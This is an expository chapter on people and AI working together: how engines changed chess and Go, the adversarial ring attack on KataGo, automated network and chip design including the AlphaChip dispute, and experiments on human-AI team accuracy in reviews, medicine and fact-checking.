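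Weaker players therefore benefited most. Among players active during the 1980s, the standard deviation of ratings grew by about 7 points in Western Europe and 15 in the Soviet Union, so access seems to have kept the gap between strong and weak players from widening as fast.

Practising against chess computers also gave players little practice at exploiting careless mistakes, because the computers rarely made them. A serious mistake by the opponent raised the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points for players without access to these computers, but by slightly under 30 for players with access. Players with access still won more often, even in games where the opponent made such a mistake.

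### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Chess computers overtook one group of players after another, while Go professionals lost their lead within two years. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's top choice. The move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so estimates of 52 and 55 percent gave a score of 97.

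The average quality of human play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. After 2016, players also tended to play new sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers counted a sequence as new if no earlier game in their records contained it.

Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, the new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which reduced the difference to 0.09, so players now lost little on average by trying a new move.

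Several checks suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 percent improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorised answers would rarely apply because 99 percent of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. This meant that human moves copied from such games would no longer count as new, but the trend barely changed.

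The study had no group of professionals without access to the programs, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the chess-computer study, though a coincidence is unlikely after 66 years of little change. KataGo's evaluations may also have been biased towards players who had learned from it, even where those evaluations were wrong. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of the same question, found that seeing a program's reasoning seemed to improve players' decisions. That would help explain why the release of programs people could run themselves mattered, in addition to AlphaGo's published games.

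### Lessons from AlphaZero

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to four leading chess grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns, which they called concepts, that accompanied particular plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another program could learn it from examples. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and used them as puzzles.

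The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages in the study correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 afterwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence. One of the four gained only one puzzle, the second set may have been easier, and nobody tested a comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis. Answers counted as right only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured agreement with the program.

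One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but connecting it to the sacrifice may have been new. Even after studying the concepts, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

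### Who gains when everyone has an engine

Most players have no research team and can't interpret a machine's moves as well as a grandmaster can. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,251 people on Lichess, a free chess site where anyone can ask Stockfish to analyse a finished game. The site doesn't show who requested an analysis, so they used games against programs, where the human player almost certainly made the request.

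People asked for feedback on 15 percent of these games, more often after winning (21 percent) than after losing (11 percent). Players who had analysed more of their losses later played slightly more accurately, while those who had analysed more of their wins played slightly less accurately. Both effects disappeared once the researchers corrected for motivation, which suggests that keen players would have improved anyway.

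The correction is open to doubt because it relies partly on whether a player had already used the analysis feature, and keen players probably try it sooner. The study also covered only each person's first 50 games against programs, which took 53 days on average. It is therefore evidence against quick gains from casual use, but it does not test for the slower improvement that professionals showed over several years.

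Stronger players used the feedback better. The improvement associated with it was about 75 percent larger in the stronger half of the sample, though this comparison did not adjust for motivation. Gaessler and Piezunka found that weaker players benefited more, but the two results are compatible because the best players of the 1980s had little to learn from machines weaker than themselves. Stockfish can correct everyone, so the benefit now depends more on whether a player studies and understands the corrections.

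Riedl and Bogert also asked whether engines made openings less varied. They compared the variety of openings on Lichess in the 15 days before and after each of 42 site updates. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates involving the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after the others. The fall was only just statistically significant, but it was larger, at 0.27, over 30-day periods. The researchers counted an update as involving the feature if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a rough guide to whether it changed how people used engines.

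Openings can become more alike even while players try more new moves, as the Go professionals did. Shin and colleagues measured departures from past games, while Riedl and Bogert measured differences among current games. If everyone abandons an old opening for the same new one, their games depart further from past games but become more like one another.

### A weakness that people had missed

Studying an engine can also reveal its mistakes. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without noticing that it could lose a huge group of stones to a simple trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how another program found the trick.

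The attacking program started from random play and trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attack then lost all 1,000 test games.

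They trained the attacker again, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

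Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent.

A human partner who knew the trick could tell when to overrule KataGo. This would rarely help in ordinary games, because the ring seldom appears unless an opponent tries to create it.

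### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that contained the trick. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo did little search. But after the attacker trained further, it won 47 percent of games against a version that searched much more. It still captured a ring, but built it slightly differently.

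*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this repair on later versions and tried two others:

- **More examples.** KataGo's developers kept adding positions to its training, including some from the newer attacks. Another attacker still won 56 percent of games against the version of May 2024 when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The final program reliably beat the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81 percent of games at a lower search setting, after using less than 5 percent as much computation as the defence.
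- **A different network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The new program reached professional strength and fell for the same trick.

The third result ruled out the convolutional network as the main cause. The researchers think self-play is more likely, because training against an opponent with the same blind spots does little to correct them. Their evidence is indirect. People see the different rings as variations on one trick and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each variation almost separately.

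The repairs made attacks require more resources and become less reliable, and more search usually helped. KataGo's training has continued since these tests, so versions newer than the May 2024 one may resist attacks better.

### Playing for a living

Most defeated champions kept competing. Kasparov was still the top-ranked chess player when he retired in 2005, eight years after losing to Deep Blue, and Ke Jie won more international Go titles after his losses to AlphaGo. Lee Sedol said soon after his match that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, but he retired in November 2019, at 36, saying that even the best human player would remain below a machine that nobody could defeat. A month later he lost a farewell match 2–1 to HanDol, a Korean program, despite a two-stone head start in two of the games.

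The work changed for players who stayed. An essay in The New Atlantis (2019) describes elite chess players running engines around the clock and preparing 15 or more moves in advance. Judit Polgár, once ranked eighth in the world, recalled that by the early 2000s players who did not use engines fell behind. The engines often rated her creative ideas poorly. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then ranked sixth, warned against relying on engines too much, because a player used to reading computer lines may not start thinking when the game begins.

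Demand for human chess remains high. People play more than 90 million games a month on Lichess alone, according to Riedl and Bogert. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and the Esports World Cup offered $1.5 million for chess in 2025, even though a free phone program could have beaten every contestant in both events.

Engines helped build this audience. Broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board, so viewers who can't judge the position can see who is winning and when a player has made a mistake. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer who built a popular site for following Magnus Carlsen's games, told The New Atlantis that chess on Norwegian television depended on both Carlsen and computer analysis.

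Contests between engines also have fans, and in 2018 Chess.com streamed one continuously for a month. Matches between people and engines drew their largest audiences when the result was uncertain. By DeepMind's count, more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo play Lee, but a match without a handicap now offers little suspense.

Better preparation can also make human contests dull. All 12 regular games of the 2018 world chess championship were draws, and Magnus Carlsen beat Fabiano Caruana only in faster tiebreak games. Shorter time limits and shuffled starting positions are meant to bring back situations that players haven't already studied with an engine. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 70 percent thought playing style would lose its meaning if chess were solved, but all agreed that surprise and variety still matter in games between people.

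### What the audience is paying for

Audiences pay to watch people compete, so stronger engines don't replace chess professionals. Viewers want to see whether Carlsen himself can find the best move under pressure. People likewise watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster.

Cheating is a threat because spectators cannot tell whether the players are competing without an engine's help. Organisers can compare a player's moves with an engine's, much as Kenneth Regan did for the freestyle tournaments, but honest players also choose many of the engine's moves, especially after years of studying with one. A cheat may also need help at only one or two moments in a game. Suspicion alone can do damage. In 2022, Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. Niemann denied cheating at the board, and an investigation for the international chess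 federation found no evidence that he had.

The survival of professional players is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which buyers want only the result. A company that needs a manual translated has no reason to care if the translator was under pressure, and it will choose a machine that does the job as well for less. Showing that people want human-made services in general would require separate evidence.

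Chess itself includes work of this kind. Players once used their own analysis and hundreds of games to establish whether an opening was sound, but now they use an engine. They still choose which openings to investigate, but they have little reason to pay a person for a more accurate evaluation of a position.

A chess coach's pupils can get the best move from an engine for free, but *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players and should take their skill into account. The best move may work only if the player can find several difficult moves afterwards. A good coach can recommend a simpler move and make the pupil study losses as well as wins. Software could learn to do much of this too, in which case coaches would depend more on pupils who want a person to teach them.

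## Automated design of neural networks and chips, from 2016

AlphaZero's designers put very little chess knowledge into their program, but they still had to choose the layout of its neural network. Experts usually needed a lot of trial and error to make such choices. By 2016, some researchers were trying to automate this work through neural architecture search, in which a program proposes layouts, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. Google later used a similar method to arrange the parts of its AI chips.

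### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to generate descriptions of other networks. They tested the designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes.

The controller described a network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picked the height, width and number of the filters (a convolutional network's pattern detectors) from four options each. It also chose which earlier layers would feed into the new one. Even ignoring those connections, these options allowed 64 different layers and about 10²⁷ different 15-layer networks.

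The program trained each proposed network on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R was this accuracy cubed, which magnifies differences between good networks. Improving from 93 to 94 percent, for example, raises R from 0.804 to 0.831. The controller's own weights θ then changed by the rule

θ ← θ + α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ)

Here α is a step size, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and P(aₜ) is the probability the controller gave its choice at step t. As with AlphaGo's moves in self-play, choices that led to above-average results became more likely and the others less likely.

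Zoph and Le tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the time taken as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, but *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives it as two weeks.

The best design found by the search misclassified 4.47 percent of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent. This was slightly lower than the 3.74 percent error of a comparable version of DenseNet, a family of networks designed by people, but higher than the 3.46 percent of the best DenseNet, which was the best human design.

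People also helped the controller by deciding where two of the layers would go and having it design blocks of three layers at once to keep the search manageable. In another experiment, the controller could also choose how far the filters moved at each step. This gave it more possible designs, but its best one had an error of 6.01 percent, compared with 5.50 percent without that option.

### Searching for a building block

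Repeating such a search on a larger set of images would have taken too much computation, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues had the controller design only a small building block, called a cell, using the smaller CIFAR-10 set. People fixed the overall structure of the network and decided how many copies of the cell to stack.

Each cell had five steps. At each step, the controller picked two earlier outputs, one of 13 operations to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. This allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ sets of choices for one cell, although many give the same cell. The researchers chose the 13 operations because they were common in published networks.

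The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The researchers then stacked the best cell into a larger network, NASNet, and trained it on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 82.7 percent, 1.2 percentage points above that of the best published human design. SENet, a hand-designed network then unpublished, was equally accurate but needed almost 80 percent more computation per image.

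*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the same cells but replaced the controller with evolution. The program maintained a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with a small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. In five runs of each method, evolution and the controller reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster at first and found networks that needed less computation. A run of 20,000 networks took 450 GPUs about a week. An enlarged version of the best design reached 83.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

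### Where the gains came from

The accuracy of a network found by automated search depends on the search method, the search space and the training recipe. People chose the search space and the recipe, so a new accuracy record didn't show that the search method was mainly responsible for it.

On CIFAR-10, NASNet's automatically searched design beat the best hand-designed network in the comparison only when both used cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image. With cutout, NASNet's largest version had an error of 2.40 percent, compared with 2.56 percent for the hand-designed network. Without it, NASNet's error was 2.97 percent and the hand-designed network's was 2.86 percent.

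Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with a reasonable amount of computing. Earlier studies had compared their methods with as few as one random network. Li and Talwalkar's first version trained hundreds of random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. Their second version used weight sharing, in which all the candidates use a single set of trained weights, so the program can score each one without training it separately. They compared random search with DARTS, a leading method that gives every possible operation an adjustable weight and keeps the operations with the largest weights.

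| Method, all using the DARTS search space | Total search cost (GPU-days) | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the original DARTS study, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 designs | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

Better random search reduced DARTS's lead from 0.51 percentage points to 0.07. The smaller figure slightly overstates how well random search did, because five repeats of the weight-sharing version did worse than the first run, and the average error over all six was 2.92 percent. Even so, most of DARTS's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with a weak version of random search.

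Results on language were even less favourable to the searched designs. Zoph and Le had also searched for a unit for networks that predict the next word. Their best model had a perplexity of 62.4 (lower is better), down from the previous best of 66.0. By 2019, according to figures Li and Talwalkar collected, a network built from the much older LSTM unit had reached 57.3 with better training.

Random search still selects the best of many designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed the selection too. For each of eight search methods and five sets of images, they drew eight random designs from the method's own search space, trained them with the method's own recipe, and compared their average accuracy with that of eight searched designs. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse than the random ones. Further tests on CIFAR-10,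 most of them using the DARTS search space, show how much each part of the process mattered:

| What changed | Who chose it | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe, from simplest to most elaborate | Mostly people | Over 3 points |
| Searched designs instead of random ones | The search program | At most 0.69 points |
| Deliberately worse set of operations | People | 0.18 points |
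| Random seed used in training | Chance | 0.13 points on average |

Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst was 96.18 percent accurate and the best 97.56 percent. The differences were so small that, in a smaller test, changing the random seed reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs of networks. A search space can therefore contain more designs than anyone could test and yet vary little in quality, because its builders have already excluded the bad ideas.

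Human expertise accounted for most of the accuracy in these experiments, but its share was slightly smaller than the table suggests. The elaborate recipe included longer training, larger networks and AutoAugment, a way of altering training images that was itself found by automated search. Yang and colleagues also tested only methods that needed less than four GPU-days. The evolutionary search, which needed much more computation, clearly beat random search when both used the same search space and training code.

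### Starting from school mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) responded in *AutoML-Zero* by giving the search fewer human ideas. They searched for entire learning algorithms instead of network layouts. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. The instructions came from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, chosen because students typically learn them by high school. The list left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

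All the programs started empty and improved through evolution. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change what an instruction worked on, or rewrite one of the three parts at random.

Useful programs are so rare in such a wide space that as few as one in 10¹² may solve even a trivial task. The researchers typically used 100 to 1,000 ordinary processor cores for five days, and each core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. That is at most about 4 × 10¹² programs, so random guessing would have found only a few solutions to the trivial task.

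Evolution also rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, then improved them with other techniques researchers already knew. When training examples were scarce, it produced something like dropout, which disables random parts of a network to stop it memorising the data.

These rediscoveries were impressive but small in scale. The search tasks required telling two kinds of image apart after each image had been reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers, and the programs had to beat simple networks rather than the best image classifiers of 2020. People still chose the tasks, the three-part structure and the score. They also made the search practical with engineering tricks. For example, recognising programs that did the same thing in different ways made the search four times faster.

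### Arranging the parts of a chip

Google's researchers used a similar approach for floorplanning, which means deciding where the large parts of a chip go. A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and far more small components called standard cells. A good floorplan keeps the wires between them short and leaves enough room for the wires to pass.

Routing every wire takes a long time, so designers often estimate a wire's length by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the points it connects. For points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (3, 1), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

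In the method that Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, a neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then places the standard cells, and the system calculates a reward:

R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated wire length, C measures how crowded the wires are, and D measures how tightly the components are packed. People set the weights λ and γ. As in Zoph and Le's search, the reward comes only after a design is complete, and it is used to adjust the network to make good choices more likely.

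Google later named the method AlphaChip. The network can train on blocks from earlier chips before it works on a new one. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this with how human experts improve as they design more chips.

The *Nature* paper claimed that the method produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area. Engineers could take months to produce a floorplan. The researchers had used the method on a version of the TPU, Google's AI chip.

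### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other experts doubted that the method was better than existing software. Simulated annealing, a much older technique, starts with any layout and tries small random changes. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls over time, so the program explores widely at first and later rejects more of the changes that make the layout worse.

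In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared Google's published code with a strengthened version of annealing and with other placement programs. They released new public test cases and used commercial software to measure the finished layouts, since a good score on the reward formula doesn't guarantee a good chip. Markov (2023), who had worked on chip layout for more than 25 years, reviewed the evidence and concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had undermined the integrity of Google's paper.

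In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal withdrew an accompanying article the next day. Andrew Kahng, one of the paper's reviewers, had praised the work in that article but had since changed his mind. He also co-authored the critical comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

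Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the method in *That Chip Has Sailed*. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, their main technical objection was that the critics had not first trained the network on other chips, a step called pre-training, and had used far less computing power. This is a serious objection because the method is supposed to improve with experience. But Google did not release a pre-trained network until September 2024. Cheng and colleagues then tested that release and the new guidance on pre-training, and still listed the benefits of pre-training and the method's performance on larger designs as unconfirmed.

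Markov also wrote that before publication, Google had rejected internal allegations of fraud. *That Chip Has Sailed* denies that any fraud occurred and reports that the person who alleged it told a Google investigator that he had no evidence.

*Nature* published an addendum to the paper in September 2024 and removed the warning. Goldie and colleagues describe this as complete vindication, while Markov replied that the paper's main problems remained. One such problem, according to a reader's comment under an article by Halper in *Communications of the ACM*, is that the original work used a commercial program for an initial placement without disclosing it, so some of the credit might belong to that program. Goldie and colleagues tried to show in the addendum that this did not matter, but according to the comment they used only one new test case, with much less wiring than the original ones.

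The journal let the paper stand, but that doesn't settle how AlphaChip compares with the best alternatives. A fair comparison would require results on public test chips, with enough training and computing power for AlphaChip and equally careful tuning for the alternatives.

### Use in real chips

The best evidence for AlphaChip is that Google kept using it. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip designed more blocks and better layouts with each of three TPU generations, and the chipmaker MediaTek announced in 2024 that it would use the method too. By October 2026, Google had used AlphaChip on four TPU generations, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). These reports come from Google and AlphaChip's creators, but a company is unlikely to keep using a tool on such expensive products if its layouts are poor. Continued use is weaker evidence that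 AlphaChip beats other software, because outsiders can't see what the same chips would have looked like without it.

Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million within months of its launch in December 2025. They say AlphaChip once surprised engineers with a ring-shaped arrangement that worked better than conventional ones. Their new system is meant to optimise a whole chip at once instead of dozens of separate blocks. When investors valued the company at $4 billion in early 2026, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that it had no commercial chip or public test results.

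### Which design work passed to the machine

In both fields, programs took over proposing and comparing thousands of designs within limits that people had set. For neural networks, they mostly designed the details of a cell, and for chips, they positioned macros in some blocks. Even Ricursive's more ambitious tool starts after engineers have specified the chip, chosen its architecture, written its logic and verified it, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*.

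People also kept control of the evaluator, the program or test that scores each candidate. A good evaluator is easier to design for image classifiers, where accuracy on new images measures most of what builders want, than for chips, where the reward formula covers only part of what makes a layout good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that power delivery and electrical behaviour also matter, and proposes learning the reward from layouts made by human experts. Engineers would then contribute examples of good layouts instead of a formula.

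Newer methods have surpassed the early searches for neural network designs. The transformer, which people designed in 2017, became the basis of modern language models, while no cell found by automated search had comparable influence. Language models have also changed how the search works. They can propose changes to ordinary computer code, so people don't have to list the possible operations first.

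## Experiments on people working with AI, 2020 to 2026

Researchers never ran a controlled test of how much a person adds to a chess engine, but they have run many similar tests on other tasks, from spotting fake hotel reviews to diagnosing skin disease. The most informative tests measure people alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

### A hundred experiments with all three results

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 preregistered meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that met their criteria supplied 370 effect sizes. In more than 95 percent of the human-machine systems, the machine gave advice and a person made the final decision.

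The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a lead of 6.4 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
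|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (team against person alone) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy (team against its better member) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

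People did clearly better with the machine than without it, but on average the team did worse than the better of the two alone. Working with a machine improved people's results when they were the better performer. When the machine was better, adding a person lowered its result by about half a standard deviation on average.

Participants in decision tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to establish that synergy in those tasks was above zero. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any single arrangement. The augmentation figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that favourable results were more likely to be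 published. They found no such signs for synergy.

Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, though many designers had hoped that either would help people use its advice more wisely.

### When overruling the machine helps

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether the writer of a hotel review had really stayed at the hotel. The machine alone was right 73 percent of the time, and people alone were right 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. People with the machine's advice were right 69 percent of the time, four points lower than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

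The bird-classification test, in which the team reached 90 percent, came from the same study. It used the same interface and an equally accurate machine, so the machine's accuracy can't explain why one team gained and the other lost. People were better than the machine at classifying birds but worse at judging reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong.

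As in the earlier chess example, overriding a machine helps only when the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrides it 12 times, correcting five errors and changing seven right answers to wrong ones. The team then gets 90 + 5 − 7 = 88 cases right.

The person in this example is quite good at spotting errors. They caught five of the machine's ten errors (50 percent) and rejected only seven of its 90 right answers (8 percent). They still lowered the score because the machine's right answers were nine times as common as its errors. Let a be the machine's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the person rescues, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

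human margin = (1 − a) × r − a × s

The margin is positive only if r/s exceeds a/(1 − a). When the machine is 73 percent accurate, the person has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. The threshold rises to 9 at 90 percent accuracy and to 99 at 99 percent.

### Doctors with a language model

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found the same problem among experts. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches and cites medical sources, and could change their own.

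With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But the study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 percent), while the physicians with its help were right in 608. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34 percent) and answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (10 percent). They were therefore about three times as likely to correct an error as to reject a right answer. To be more accurate than CORA alone, they needed to be more than seven times as likely.

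CORA's citations made the physicians more willing to accept its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These were exam-style questions from existing benchmarks, which may overstate the machine's ability. In a separate test on open-ended questions from newly published case reports, CORA answered only 62 percent correctly with a Llama 4 model, the family used in the physician study. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, and the physicians did not take the open-ended test.

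Randomised trials of diagnosis and patient care had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared asking the AI for a first opinion with asking it for a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis, but physicians using the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

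*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two measured combined scores for diagnosis and management, and clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on average (95 percent interval 0.7 to 9.1). The expected result in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is of little use for predicting how much a particular hospital would gain.

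### Generative AI and letting each side answer separately

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would produce more synergy, especially in creation tasks. Their automated meta-analysis of newer experiments, all with generative AI, found average augmentation of +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but average synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure is based on 54 experiments. Without eight unusual ones, it was −0.20, which was still clearly negative.

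Teams did somewhat better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87.

People and machines can also answer separately, with a rule choosing between their answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system was right on 87.7 percent of fact-checking items and individual people on 75.1 percent. On the items where the AI had low confidence, its accuracy fell to 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Using people's answers on those items made the combination significantly more accurate than the AI alone, without anyone having to overrule the AI.

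The method depends on the machine being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and it has worked less well elsewhere. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on a wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI's 68.9 percent. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have gained no more than 8.9 points.

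*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. The researchers collected answers to 3,957 questions, counting the most common answer among three people as the human answer. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3 percent to 78 percent. The researchers tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers in 260 configurations, but even the best rule in each did 0.3 points worse on average than people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They had excluded question sets that were easy for the AI, so the possible gain in ordinary work may be smaller.

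Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from the AI, with reasons, before asking them to answer. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, but it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on questions the AI got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the others. The researchers caution that the comparison does not establish cause, but it suggests that advice can make people repeat the AI's errors and so lose the independence that made their answers useful.

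### A team that beat both sides

The best evidence of synergy when a person makes the final decision comes from a preregistered classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-nine participants repeatedly decided how much of a product to order without knowing future demand. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to hold leftover stock if they ordered too much.

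| Who decided | Average score (normalised profit) |
|---|---|
| Person with a conventional algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model with the same algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person with the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

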